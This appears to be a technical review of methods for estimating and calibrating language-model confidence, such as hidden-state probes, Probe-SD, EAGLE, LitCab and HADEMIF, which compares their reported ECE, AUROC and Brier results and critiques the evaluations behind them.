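An engineer first has to decide which hidden state to read. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of Qwen3 14B (40 layers) and Ministral 3 8B (34 layers), two reasoning models that write out a chain of thought before their final answer. Probes on fairly early layers did better than chance. The best results formed a broad plateau a little past the middle, at about layers 21 to 27 for Qwen and 20 to 24 for Ministral. Probes on layers closer to the output did worse on new question sets.

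The token position at which a probe reads the hidden state determines what its confidence can mean. A probe at the last token of the question, before the model writes anything, can only estimate whether the model will answer correctly, so it gives every answer to that question the same confidence. A probe at the answer's own tokens or after them can in principle distinguish one answer from another. Xi and colleagues compared seven positions, from the end of the reasoning to the token where the model states its confidence. They settled on the last token before the answer, the only position that was stable across models, question sets and sampling temperatures. A reasoning model has often named its answer in the chain of thought by then, so the hidden state can contain information about that particular answer.

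The training labels also affect what a probe can learn. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* used both right-or-wrong labels for single answers and the share of 50 sampled answers that were right. The share is a less noisy measure of how reliably the model answers a question, but it is the same for every answer to that question, right or wrong.

A more complex probe seems to add little. Xi and colleagues replaced the logistic function with a small neural network of 256 hidden units. For Qwen, this lowered ECE on Natural Questions from 0.079 to 0.039 but raised it on TriviaQA from 0.015 to 0.024, and AUROC barely changed on either dataset. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), which uses correctness probes to steer a model's answers, likewise reports that modest nonlinearity is enough and that joining the hidden states of the top three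 to five layers brings no meaningful gain.

### Why an unregularised probe becomes too certain

Most of CaT's phrase tasks have 2,000 training questions, and the hidden state of Llama 2 7B has 4,096 entries. With so many more weights than examples, a probe can fit any set of marks perfectly. Suppose the 2,000 hidden states are in general position, which here means that none of them is an exact combination of the others. The equations

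$$w\cdot h_i + b = t_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,2000$$

then have a solution for any targets t. Setting t to 1 for every right answer and −1 for every wrong one separates the two groups completely, with confidences of 0.73 and 0.27 and an average log loss of 0.31. Multiplying w and b by 10 changes the confidences to 0.99995 and 0.00005 and cuts the loss to 0.00005. A larger multiple lowers it further, so training keeps pushing the outputs towards 0 and 1.

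This argument holds even if the correctness labels are wrong. A probe trained on randomly shuffled labels would fit them just as well and with equally high confidence, but its confidence on new questions would be worthless.

Even thousands of training answers may not prevent a linear probe from fitting random labels. In 1965 Thomas Cover showed that a flat boundary has a one-half chance of separating randomly labelled points when there are about twice as many points as dimensions. Xi and colleagues fitted their Qwen probe to 9,987 answers with hidden states of 5,120 entries, so they had slightly fewer than two answers per dimension. By Cover's formula, a linear probe would have about a 99% chance of perfectly separating that many points even if coin flips decided their labels.

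The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the loss:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here ℓ is the log loss on one answer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Multiplying the weights by 10 now raises the penalty a hundredfold, which discourages the large weights that produce near-certain confidence. Xi and colleagues tried eleven strengths and chose between them on separate TriviaQA questions. The best penalty for Ministral was 200 times weaker than the best for Qwen, so an engineer can't just copy a value from one model to another. With the weakest penalty, the fitting algorithm failed to converge properly, as one would expect if the weights were still growing.

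A penalty limits overconfidence but doesn't guarantee calibration. One that is too strong pulls every confidence towards the average accuracy, while one that is too weak leaves the outputs extreme. A second calibration step, such as Platt scaling on the probe's outputs, can correct the remaining miscalibration. This step needs answers that weren't used to train the probe, because an overfitted probe looks perfectly calibrated on its training answers.

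When there are too few marked answers to hold out a separate set, an engineer can use cross-fitting. The engineer splits the questions into two halves, trains a probe on each half and uses it to score the other. All sampled answers to a question must go in the same half, because otherwise the probe can do well by recognising questions from its training data.

### P(IK) and other early probes

P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, comes from a probe at the end of the question. On CaT's phrase and sentence tasks with Llama 2 7B, it averaged an ECE of 0.225 and an acc@50 of 0.384. The model's own sequence confidence was better on both measures, at 0.118 and 0.451. P(IK) is computed before the model answers, so it is the same for a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question. The small training sets may have hurt its results as much. TruthfulQA provides only 397 training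 questions, about a tenth of the number of entries in the hidden state.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell moved the probe to the end of a finished statement. They had models read true and false sentences on topics such as cities and chemical elements, trained a small network on the hidden states, and tested it on a topic left out of training. It labelled between 71% and 83% of the sentences correctly on average, depending on the model. The title overstates what they tested, because the models were reading other people's false sentences, not lying. They scored the network on accuracy, which doesn't show whether its outputs are calibrated probabilities.

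Two methods from 2024 estimate confidence directly. InternalInspector reads attention, feed-forward and hidden activations from all layers, and its training pulls the representations of right answers together and away from those of wrong ones. ActCab is much simpler. It trains a linear layer on the last layer's activations, replacing the labels of 0 and 1 with softer targets based on the accuracy of answers with similar confidence. Softer targets address the cause of overfitting, since a probe that fits a target of 0.7 outputs about 0.7 rather than 1.

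### A trivia probe on other questions

Xi and colleagues tested whether a probe stays calibrated when the questions change. They trained the probe on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to EntityQuestions (simple questions about named people, places and works), Natural Questions and SimpleQA Verified. Each test had 1,000 questions, with ten sampled responses each. The table compares the probe with the confidence the model states after its answer.

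| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.729 | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| Qwen, EntityQuestions | 0.267 | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 0.440 | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |
| Qwen, SimpleQA Verified | 0.066 | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.627 | 0.704 |
| Ministral, TriviaQA | 0.664 | 0.247 | 0.023 | 0.669 | 0.919 |
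| Ministral, EntityQuestions | 0.207 | 0.627 | 0.043 | 0.734 | 0.902 |
| Ministral, Natural Questions | 0.370 | 0.513 | 0.106 | 0.643 | 0.816 |
| Ministral, SimpleQA Verified | 0.061 | 0.761 | 0.146 | 0.531 | 0.628 |

The last probe ECE comes from a slightly earlier version of Ministral's probe, which read the next layer up.

Isotonic regression on Qwen's stated confidence gave good calibration on TriviaQA without a probe, with an ECE of 0.013. But its average ECE on the three other sets was 0.274, against 0.062 for the probe in the same tests. The probe also ranked answers much better on TriviaQA, while isotonic regression can't improve the ranking.

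Token probabilities did worst, with the average probability of Qwen's answer tokens reaching an AUROC of only 0.636 on TriviaQA. This is probably because the model has already named the answer in its reasoning, so it is nearly certain to repeat it whether or not it is true. A logistic regression on four surface features (response length, stated confidence, token probability and number of hesitations) reached 0.858, well below the probe's 0.948.

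The SimpleQA Verified results are weaker than the ECE suggests. Only 6.6% of Qwen's answers are correct, so an ECE of 0.075 probably means its average confidence is about 0.14, twice its accuracy. The probe's Brier score was 0.076 for Qwen and 0.116 for Ministral, while a constant confidence equal to the accuracy would have scored about 0.06 for both. Choosing that constant requires knowing the accuracy in advance, but the comparison shows how little the probe adds on questions the model almost never gets right.

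The result on other question sets also depends on the exact probe. For each model, forty combinations of layer, readout and penalty were practically tied on the TriviaQA validation questions. For Qwen, the worst of the forty had an ECE of 0.079 instead of 0.014 on EntityQuestions, and 0.164 instead of 0.078 on Natural Questions. These errors are still far lower than those of the stated confidence, but the choice of settings alone can produce differences this large between two probes.

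On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the trivia probe still ranked answers well, but its confidence was far too low. Its AUROC was 0.864, against 0.638 for the stated confidence, but its ECE was 0.398. Because 94% of the answers were right, the probe's average confidence must have been only about 0.55. Xi and colleagues point out that they fitted the probe's scale on data where accuracy was 73%, but that can't fully explain the gap, since 0.55 is also well below 0.73. Because the ranking is good, a few mathematics answers marked right or wrong would probably be enough to correct the scale.

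### Teaching the model to state the probe's value

Most users never see hidden states, so Xi and colleagues used the probe to produce training data. In their method, Probe-SD, the reasoning model generates 20 responses to each TriviaQA question, and the probe scores each response. A program then replaces every confidence number in the response with the probe's value. In one example, the model named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The correct answer is Glasgow. The program changed 85 to 66 in the reasoning and after the answer, and left the rest of the text unchanged.

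A second model filters out responses whose wording no longer suits the new number, such as one that says "definitely" next to a 35. Xi and colleagues then fine-tune the base version of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining responses. The resulting model states its confidence in ordinary text, without the probe. In a variant, Probe-SD-Q, all the responses to a question get the probe's average score for that question.

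The table gives Qwen's averages over the three question sets other than TriviaQA.

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Isotonic regression on it | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
| Probe on the original model | 0.062 | 0.795 | 0.126 |
| Probe-SD | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| Probe-SD-Q | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |
| ConfTuner | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |
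| Probe-SD with measured accuracy as the label | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |

Probe-SD keeps most of the probe's ranking ability but loses some of its calibration. ConfTuner, an earlier method that trains the stated number directly with a Brier loss, ranks answers better than Probe-SD and has a slightly lower Brier score. However, ConfTuner trains only the final number. When the model's reasoning also mentioned a confidence, it differed from the final number by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for Probe-SD.

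The labels in the last row are the share of right answers among each question's samples. They estimate the model's accuracy on a question more closely than the probe does, so it is surprising that training on them produces a worse model. Xi and colleagues compared these labels with a version that had the same spread but ranked the training responses as the probe does. Test questions that the models got right less than 5% of the time accounted for 92% of the difference in Brier score between the two. Their explanation is that the probe's label depends only on information in the hidden state, which the new model can learn to use, whereas measured accuracy also varies in ways that the model can only memorise question by question. Models reproduced the probe-ranked labels more closely in training, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

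### Pooling over many tokens

A probe can also combine the hidden states of a whole passage. The simplest way is mean pooling, which averages them. Attention pooling takes a weighted average and learns the weights. With a trained query vector q, the pooled vector is

$$\sum_t a_t h_t,\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{q\cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q\cdot h_s}}$$

The difference matters when only one token indicates that the answer may be wrong. Suppose a trained readout gives 19 tokens a score of 2 and one token a score of −6. Mean pooling gives a score of 1.6 and a confidence of 0.83, which hides the low-scoring token much as sequence confidence can hide one doubtful token. If attention pooling puts 80% of its weight on that token, the score is −4.4 and the confidence is 0.01. Because attention pooling can put most of its weight on one token, it can detect a decisive token, but it also produces extreme confidences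 when it weights the wrong one.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 built to forecast news events. They added covariance pooling, which reduces each token's hidden state to two lists of 64 numbers, multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, and averages each product over all tokens. The averaged products show which parts of the hidden state tend to be large together, which a plain average of the hidden states can't show.

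Attention and covariance probes were about equally good at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, but attention probes were persistently overconfident and covariance probes were far better calibrated. Fewer trained weights can't explain the better calibration, because a covariance probe has over sixty times as many as an attention probe. Averaging over every token may keep the covariance probe's outputs moderate.

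Sarfati and colleagues chose a covariance probe at layer 21 of 36 and tested it on 302 questions with ten forecasts each. Its ECE was 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's stated probability, although the two ranked forecasts equally well (AUROC of about 0.76). The gap in ECE was smaller on two other news sources, with 0.064 against 0.089 on one and 0.140 against 0.178 on the other. They didn't recalibrate the probe, but they stopped training it when the loss on held-out questions was lowest, which limits overfitting much as a penalty does. The stated probability is a stronger baseline here than in the trivia tests because the prompt explains the Brier score and tells the model to maximise its result.

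Attention probes may not always be overconfident. On GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model, an attention probe had an ECE of 0.102, practically the same as the best linear probe's 0.097, while the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.255. On the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, a probe using simple mean pooling had an ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.287 for stated confidence.

Stated confidence can also be better calibrated than a probe. Sarfati and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics with a method that rewards calibrated statements of confidence, then applied isotonic regression to the model's stated confidence. On competition problems, the recalibrated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, compared with 0.143 for a probe without recalibration. However, the probe ranked solutions better than any other signal in the comparison, with an AUROC of 0.929, against 0.865 for token probabilities, the next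 best.

The forecasts depended surprisingly little on when the probe read the hidden states. Probes that read only the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76, so reading before the answer doesn't by itself make a probe perform as poorly as P(IK) did on CaT.

### Reading the layers without training a probe

The output layer normally takes only the last layer's hidden state as input, but a researcher can also apply it to the hidden state of an earlier layer. This technique, the logit lens, shows which token the model would predict if its computation stopped at that layer.

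According to *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, tracked confidence across the layers of several open models on MMLU. They found a "confidence correction phase" in the later layers, where the model has already chosen an option and the remaining layers mainly adjust its confidence. They also found a low-dimensional direction in the hidden states, and shifting the states along it lowered calibration error without reducing accuracy. Both findings concern multiple-choice questions, where confidence is a probability over a few listed options.

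EAGLE combines several layers into one confidence. Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, first ask the model to rate its own answer from 0 to 9. At the position where the rating will appear, they apply the output layer to each of the last k hidden states and average the resulting logits z. They then apply softmax to the ten digits alone and take the expected rating:

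$$\text{rating}=\sum_{s=0}^{9} s\,\frac{e^{\bar z_s}}{\sum_{r=0}^{9}e^{\bar z_r}}$$

If the digits 9, 7 and 2 get probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected rating is 7.0, or 0.78 after dividing by 9. Taking only the most probable digit would give a confidence of 1.

On TriviaQA, EAGLE had an ECE of 0.017 for Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.155 for semantic entropy, the best of four other methods. Its ECE was similarly low for Llama 3 70B (0.020) and Qwen2.5 72B (0.017), but much higher for Qwen2.5 7B (0.221). EAGLE was much weaker at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC between 0.615 and 0.704.

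An ECE of 0.017 with an AUROC of 0.615 suggests that most confidences lie close to the average accuracy. The ablation by Xiao and colleagues is consistent with this. For Llama 3 8B, the expected rating from the last layer alone had an ECE of 0.188, and averaging logits over layers lowered this to 0.017. Averaging didn't help when they used only the most probable digit. We would expect both results if averaging mainly flattens the distribution over digits, much as a higher temperature would. They describe the method as training-free, but they tuned its settings on labelled questions and didn't fit a temperature for any of the competing methods.

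The prompt also affects calibration. ECE for Llama 3 8B rose from 0.017 to 0.044 when the prompt left out the short explanation of the scale, and to 0.136 when the model had to explain its rating first.

EAGLE works best with the last few layers, while Xi and colleagues' probes work best near the middle. These results are compatible because EAGLE uses the model's output layer, which is trained on the last hidden state and so decodes middle layers poorly even if they contain useful information. A probe avoids this limitation by learning its own weights for each layer.

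### Truth or familiarity

A probe could predict correct answers by measuring how familiar the subject is rather than whether the answer is true, because models answer questions about famous subjects correctly more often than questions about obscure ones. If asked who wrote *Middlemarch*, such a probe would give the wrong answer, "Charlotte Brontë", the same high confidence as the correct one, "George Eliot".

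Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question tests whether a probe measures more than familiarity with the subject. The subject is the same for both, so a probe that measured only familiarity would have an AUROC of 0.5. Xi and colleagues ran this test on every question where a model's ten responses included both right and wrong answers. They compared the probe with how often each answer appeared among the ten.

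| Questions | Qwen, probe | Qwen, frequency | Ministral, probe | Ministral, frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.743 | 0.706 | 0.723 | 0.773 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.672 | 0.704 |
| Natural Questions | 0.587 | 0.610 | 0.587 | 0.630 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 0.561 | 0.512 | 0.555 | 0.533 |

The probe does better than chance, so it detects something besides the subject. But on TriviaQA, its AUROC for Qwen was 0.948 when the comparison also included right and wrong answers from different questions. Most of its success comes from separating questions the model can answer from questions it can't. Counting answers works about as well as the probe within a single question.

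Probe scores can also be used to choose among sampled answers. Xi and colleagues drew 32 responses per TriviaQA question from Qwen and kept the one with the highest probe score. The chosen response was right 77.8% of the time, against 77.1% for majority voting. At least one response was right for 87.9% of the questions. On Natural Questions the probe did worse than voting, 45.8% to 49.2%. Xiao and colleagues report that choosing among five answers by EAGLE's score raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 71.3% to 74.8%, but they compared it only with taking the first answer, and voting might have produced the same gain.

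Zorik Gekhman and colleagues argue in *Inside-Out* (2025) that hidden states contain considerably more factual knowledge than a model expresses. For each question, they measure the share of pairs in which a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. On this measure, probes beat the model's token probabilities by an average of 40% in relative terms. The probes ranked some right answers above every wrong one even though the model never produced them in 1,000 samples, a result that familiarity with the subject can't explain.

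The disagreement is partly about the choice of baseline. Gekhman and colleagues compared the probe with token probabilities, while Xi and colleagues compared it with answer frequency, which is harder to beat. A thousand samples may also include many implausible answers that are easy to reject. Xi and colleagues also trained their probe on answers to many different questions, so differences between questions dominate the loss. Training on pairs of answers to the same question might recover more of the signal that Gekhman and colleagues describe.

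Other work from 2025 supports the sceptical side. Giovanni Servedio and colleagues replaced the artificial sentences of earlier studies with more realistic ones, including statements built from models' own answers. They only partly confirmed the earlier results, and found that probes generalised poorly to the model-generated statements. In *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, Chi Seng Cheang and colleagues separated false answers that rest on a real association with the subject, such as giving the city where someone worked as her birthplace, from those that don't. The hidden states for the first kind overlapped with those for correct answers, while those for the second kind formed a separate group that a probe could detect.

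Familiarity with a person or place can't fully explain these results, however, because the trivia probe also ranked mathematics solutions well. The forecasting probes are even harder to explain as detectors of truth or recalled facts, since the outcomes were still open in the articles given to the model. They can detect how well the evidence supports a forecast. The forecasting model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when its articles mentioned the correct answer and on only 26% to 33% when they didn't. Perhaps probes mostly measure how strongly the model's information supports one answer, whatever the source of that information.

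Probes can assign high confidence to a wrong answer when the model's information points firmly to it. Xi and colleagues asked Qwen each MMLU question with its options in four different orders, and measured its confidence with a probe trained on other MMLU questions. On questions where Qwen consistently chose the same wrong option, 4% of its individual responses were right, but the probe's average confidence was 0.67. On questions where its choice changed with the order, 42% were right, but average confidence was lower, at 0.57. An operator who withholds low-confidence answers would therefore catch many guesses but let through many of the misconceptions that the model repeats consistently.

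## LitCab and HADEMIF, which adjust the logits from hidden states

LitCab and HADEMIF use the hidden state to adjust the model's logits, whereas a probe computes a confidence directly from the hidden state and leaves the token probabilities unchanged. Both methods then compute the usual sequence confidence from the adjusted token probabilities. Because every token gets its own correction, a biography or other long text can have a separate confidence for each claim.

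### LitCab's linear layer

At each token position, LitCab takes the last layer's hidden state h and adds a correction to the model's logits z:

$$z' = z + Wh + b$$

The trained matrix W has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and b holds one trained number per token. For Llama 2 7B, h has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so W and b together have about 131 million parameters, just under 2% as many as the model itself.

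The model's output layer computes z = Uh, where U is also a matrix. If LitCab takes the same vector h as input, the adjusted logits are (U + W)h + b. In that case, LitCab is in effect a retrained copy of the output layer, used only to score answers. Its size grows with the vocabulary. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, LitCab would need about 525 million parameters, or 6.5% of the model's size.

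Suppose a wrong token has a logit of 3.0, the right one has 2.5, and there are no other candidates. Their probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38. If LitCab adds −0.3 to the wrong token's logit and 0.5 to the right one's, the probabilities become 0.43 and 0.57. The right token is now more probable, but the answer doesn't change, because Liu and colleagues apply LitCab only to answers that the original model has already written. The confidence in the wrong answer falls from 0.62 to 0.43.

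### Training on right and wrong answers

LitCab learns from pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. When answers are phrases or sentences, the right answer is the dataset's reference, and the wrong ones are three sampled from the model. For biographies and other paragraph-length answers, which have no reference, Liu and colleagues use the model's own claims, sorted into correct and incorrect.

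The loss compares the adjusted sequence confidence c of the right answer y with that of each wrong answer y′:

$$L=\sum_{y'}\max\bigl(0,\;1+c(y')-c(y)\bigr)$$

Suppose the right answer has a confidence of 0.40 and the three wrong ones have 0.70, 0.30 and 0.20. The terms are 1.30, 0.90 and 0.80, so the loss is 3.00. If training raises the right answer to 0.60 and lowers the first wrong one to 0.50, the loss falls to 2.20.

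This is a max-margin loss, which normally ignores a pair of answers once the right one's confidence exceeds the wrong one's by a set margin. Here the margin is 1, the largest possible difference between two confidences, so no pair is ever ignored. Each term is the distance of the right answer's confidence from 1 plus the distance of the wrong answer's confidence from 0. These absolute differences aren't a proper scoring rule, so the loss rewards confidences of 0 and 1 even when the true probability lies between them.

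The training samples also contain almost no information about how often the model is right, which is what a calibrator most needs to learn. This is because every short-answer question supplies one right answer and three wrong ones, whether the model usually gets it right or wrong.

LitCab still lowers calibration error in practice, probably because training stops long before it reaches those extremes. Liu and colleagues start W at zero, so LitCab initially leaves the logits unchanged, and they use a very small learning rate and stop early. Its calibration therefore depends on how long it is trained, which matters for a later test on newer models.

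### LitCab's scores on CaT

The table gives ECE for Llama 2 7B.

| Task | Original | LitCab | LitCab with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.171 | 0.101 | 0.083 |
| SciQ | 0.094 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| TriviaQA | 0.112 | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.138 | 0.105 | 0.103 |
| WikiQA | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.074 |
| BioGen | 0.169 | 0.166 | 0.243 |
| WikiGen | 0.045 | 0.037 | 0.065 |
| QAMPARI | 0.290 | 0.096 | 0.104 |
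| Average | 0.137 | 0.093 | 0.104 |

The average falls by about a third, but more than half of that drop comes from QAMPARI, the task with lists of answers, and another fifth comes from Natural Questions. Without QAMPARI, the average falls by 19%. On WikiQA, neither ECE nor the Brier score changes, although Liu and colleagues write that LitCab improves calibration on all tasks.

Adding a temperature slightly improves calibration on the five phrase and sentence tasks, lowering average ECE from 0.089 to 0.084, mostly because of Natural Questions. It worsens calibration on the three long-answer tasks, and badly so on BioGen. The temperature there comes from the model's own text rather than from references, which also caused temperature scaling to do poorly on its own.

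Liu and colleagues argue mainly that LitCab improves on simpler methods because it can reorder answers by confidence and so filter out false ones. It does reorder them, but the benefit is uneven. On TriviaQA, coverage at 60% accuracy (the share of answers an operator could show while maintaining that accuracy) rose from 11.1% to 20.1%, but accuracy among the more confident half of answers (acc@50) fell from 0.500 to 0.478. LitCab apparently improved the top of the ranking and made the middle worse. On BioGen, coverage at 40% accuracy rose from 6.6% to 14.8%. Across all eight tasks, acc@50 averaged 0.461 with LitCab and 0.459 without it.

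### HADEMIF's two networks

Zhou and colleagues designed HADEMIF to control how strongly the correction applies at each token. A small neural network reads the last hidden state and outputs a positive number m for every token in the vocabulary. The decision tree described earlier, which reads entropy, margins, agreement and similar features, outputs one number d between 0 and 1. HADEMIF divides each token's probability by m raised to the power d, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

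$$p'_v=\frac{p_v\,/\,m_v^{\,d}}{\sum_w p_w\,/\,m_w^{\,d}}$$

This is the same as subtracting d log m from each logit. HADEMIF thus resembles LitCab, but with a nonlinear network in place of the matrix and a tree that sets the size of the adjustment. The network is small because its two hidden layers have only 512 units each. For Llama 2 7B, the network and the largest possible tree together have about 19 million parameters, which is 0.3% of the model's size and about a seventh of LitCab's.

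In an example with the same two tokens, the wrong token has a logit of 3.0 and the right token has a logit of 2.5. If the network gives the wrong token 0.6 and the right token 0.1, the division favours the right token.

| Tree output | Wrong token's adjusted logit | Right token's adjusted logit | Right token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 3.05 | 2.73 | 0.42 |
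| 0.8 | 3.41 | 4.34 | 0.72 |

The right token becomes more probable than the wrong one when the tree's output exceeds about 0.28. If the model generates text from the adjusted probabilities, its answer then changes from wrong to right. Zhou and colleagues present HADEMIF as a way to reduce hallucinations as well as to calibrate, so they want this effect. The correction can also turn a right answer into a wrong one if the network's values shift the logits toward the wrong token.

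A method that can change answers is harder to evaluate as a calibrator. Acc@50 can rise because the confidences rank the same answers better or because the answers improve. Zhou and colleagues don't report accuracy over all answers, and they don't state whether the original or the adjusted model wrote the answers they scored, so we can't separate the two effects in their results.

### What the tree's probability means

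Zhou and colleagues describe d as the probability that the prediction is a hallucination. But training uses only reference answers, and it raises d wherever a stronger correction makes the reference token more likely, even if the model is already right. If the two tokens in the example are swapped, so that the right one has a logit of 3.0 and a network value of 0.1 and the wrong one has 2.5 and 0.6, setting d to 0.8 raises the right token's probability from 0.62 to 0.87. The high d lowers the loss here too, although the model would have picked the right token anyway. The log loss falls further when the model is wrong (by 0.64 instead of 0.34), which probably explains why the tree's output still ranked errors fairly well in the tests on LLaMA 7B. A low d is just as ambiguous, because it may only mean that the network's correction is unreliable for that kind of token.

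The scale of d is arbitrary as well. The adjustment depends only on m raised to the power d, so squaring every network value and halving every tree output leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In the example, values of 0.36 and 0.01 with d = 0.4 again give the right token a probability of 0.72. The loss is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether the "probability of hallucination" is 0.8 or 0.4. The scale of the network's values is also arbitrary, because multiplying them all by the same number has no effect once the probabilities are rescaled.

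It is therefore better to read d as a correction strength. To get a probability of error from d, an engineer would have to fit Platt scaling or another calibrator on answers marked right or wrong, as with any raw score.

### HADEMIF's scores on CaT

Zhou and colleagues tested two versions on Llama 2 7B. In one, they keep the language model frozen and train only the tree and the network. In the other, they train the tree and network for 40 epochs, then spend five more epochs alternating between updating the language model with LoRA and updating the tree and network. Only the frozen version is strictly a post-hoc calibrator. The table gives ECE.

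| Task | Original | LitCab with temperature | HADEMIF, frozen model | HADEMIF, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.171 | 0.083 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| SciQ | 0.094 | 0.082 | 0.083 | 0.076 |
| TriviaQA | 0.112 | 0.079 | 0.080 | 0.075 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.138 | 0.103 | 0.087 | 0.058 |
| WikiQA | 0.075 | 0.074 | 0.068 | 0.055 |
| Average | 0.118 | 0.084 | 0.070 | 0.058 |

The HADEMIF paper reports a 51% cut in average ECE, from 0.118 to 0.058, but this requires fine-tuning. With the model frozen, the cut is 41%, and Natural Questions accounts for 58% of it. On the other four tasks, frozen HADEMIF has an average ECE of 0.080, compared with 0.085 for LitCab with a temperature. The two are practically equal on SciQ and TriviaQA, and the gaps on TruthfulQA and WikiQA come from a few hundred questions each, so most of the evidence that HADEMIF calibrates better comes from Natural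 Questions.

Frozen HADEMIF improves filtering mainly on TruthfulQA, where acc@50 rises from 0.314 for the original model to 0.415, and on WikiQA, where it rises from 0.388 to 0.629. On the three phrase tasks, average acc@50 barely changes, from 0.517 to 0.518. The WikiQA gain is far too large to be sampling noise if both methods scored the same answers. But they may not have, because WikiQA's answers are whole sentences, and a network trained on reference sentences could easily change what the model writes.

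On BioGen and WikiGen, the two paragraph tasks in the paper, frozen HADEMIF and LitCab both have an average ECE of 0.102, compared with 0.107 for the original model. Fine-tuning lowers HADEMIF's average to 0.096.

The HADEMIF paper has no run with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on the same data, so we can't tell how much of the fine-tuned version's advantage comes from the tree and the network. It also has no run with a constant correction strength in place of the tree. The ablations vary the size of the network, the number of cut points, the layer and the starting weights, but they don't remove the tree or the network. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tried the obvious baseline, Platt scaling of the final sequence confidence on answers marked right or wrong. Platt scaling fits only two parameters, but it might achieve much of the improvement on Natural Questions, because that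 is the phrase task where the original model is worst calibrated.

Zhou and colleagues also applied HADEMIF to seven other models, up to Llama 3 8B and LLaMA 30B, but they used only the fine-tuned version and compared it only with the unmodified model. On Llama 3 8B, average ECE on the five short-answer tasks fell from 0.090 to 0.044, about the same proportion as for Llama 2 7B. The largest drop was again on Natural Questions, from 0.126 to 0.020. Accuracy in the more confident half of answers rose on every task, by 0.032 on Natural Questions and 0.131 on WikiQA. These results suggest that the fine-tuned method works beyond one model, but they aren't evidence that the frozen version does.

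### Self-consistency and stated confidence on the same tasks

Self-consistency is HADEMIF's strongest competitor for filtering, although it needs no training. Liu and colleagues draw ten answers to each question, group those that imply each other, and use the largest group to compute the confidence. For stated confidence, they ask the model how confident it is. The coverage columns use accuracy targets of 50% for Natural Questions and WikiQA, 90% for SciQ, 60% for TriviaQA and 40% for TruthfulQA.

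| Task | acc@50, frozen HADEMIF | acc@50, self-consistency | acc@50, stated | Coverage, frozen HADEMIF | Coverage, self-consistency | ECE, self-consistency | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.315 | 0.340 | 0.254 | 11.5% | 21.7% | 0.145 | 0.516 |
| SciQ | 0.760 | 0.744 | 0.660 | 23.0% | 12.4% | 0.101 | 0.318 |
| TriviaQA | 0.480 | 0.446 | 0.404 | 23.4% | 7.9% | 0.181 | 0.431 |
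| TruthfulQA | 0.415 | 0.405 | 0.233 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.060 | 0.510 |
| WikiQA | 0.629 | 0.628 | 0.372 | 33.0% | 62.1% | 0.136 | 0.535 |
| Average | 0.520 | 0.513 | 0.385 | | | 0.125 | 0.462 |

Self-consistency and frozen HADEMIF have nearly the same average acc@50. Self-consistency has about twice the coverage on Natural Questions and WikiQA, while HADEMIF has much higher coverage on SciQ and TriviaQA. Coverage is unstable, so the exact ratios mean little, but neither method is clearly the better filter. If the graded answer also comes from the largest group, self-consistency has a further advantage, because voting may select a better answer as well as measure confidence in it.

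The ECE comparison, 0.070 for HADEMIF against 0.125 for self-consistency, is less fair because Zhou and colleagues trained HADEMIF on up to 2,000 questions per task and left the self-consistency scores uncorrected. An engineer with the same questions could correct those scores by fitting a curve from agreement to accuracy, without changing their ranking. The more lasting difference is that self-consistency takes ten generations per question here, while HADEMIF takes three for its agreement feature.

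*HalluScan* (2026), a later benchmark of hallucination detectors, has a similar result. Self-consistency had the second-highest AUROC, 0.638, but an ECE of 0.372. The best-calibrated method had an ECE of 0.083 after a correction to its scores, but its AUROC was only 0.527, hardly better than chance.

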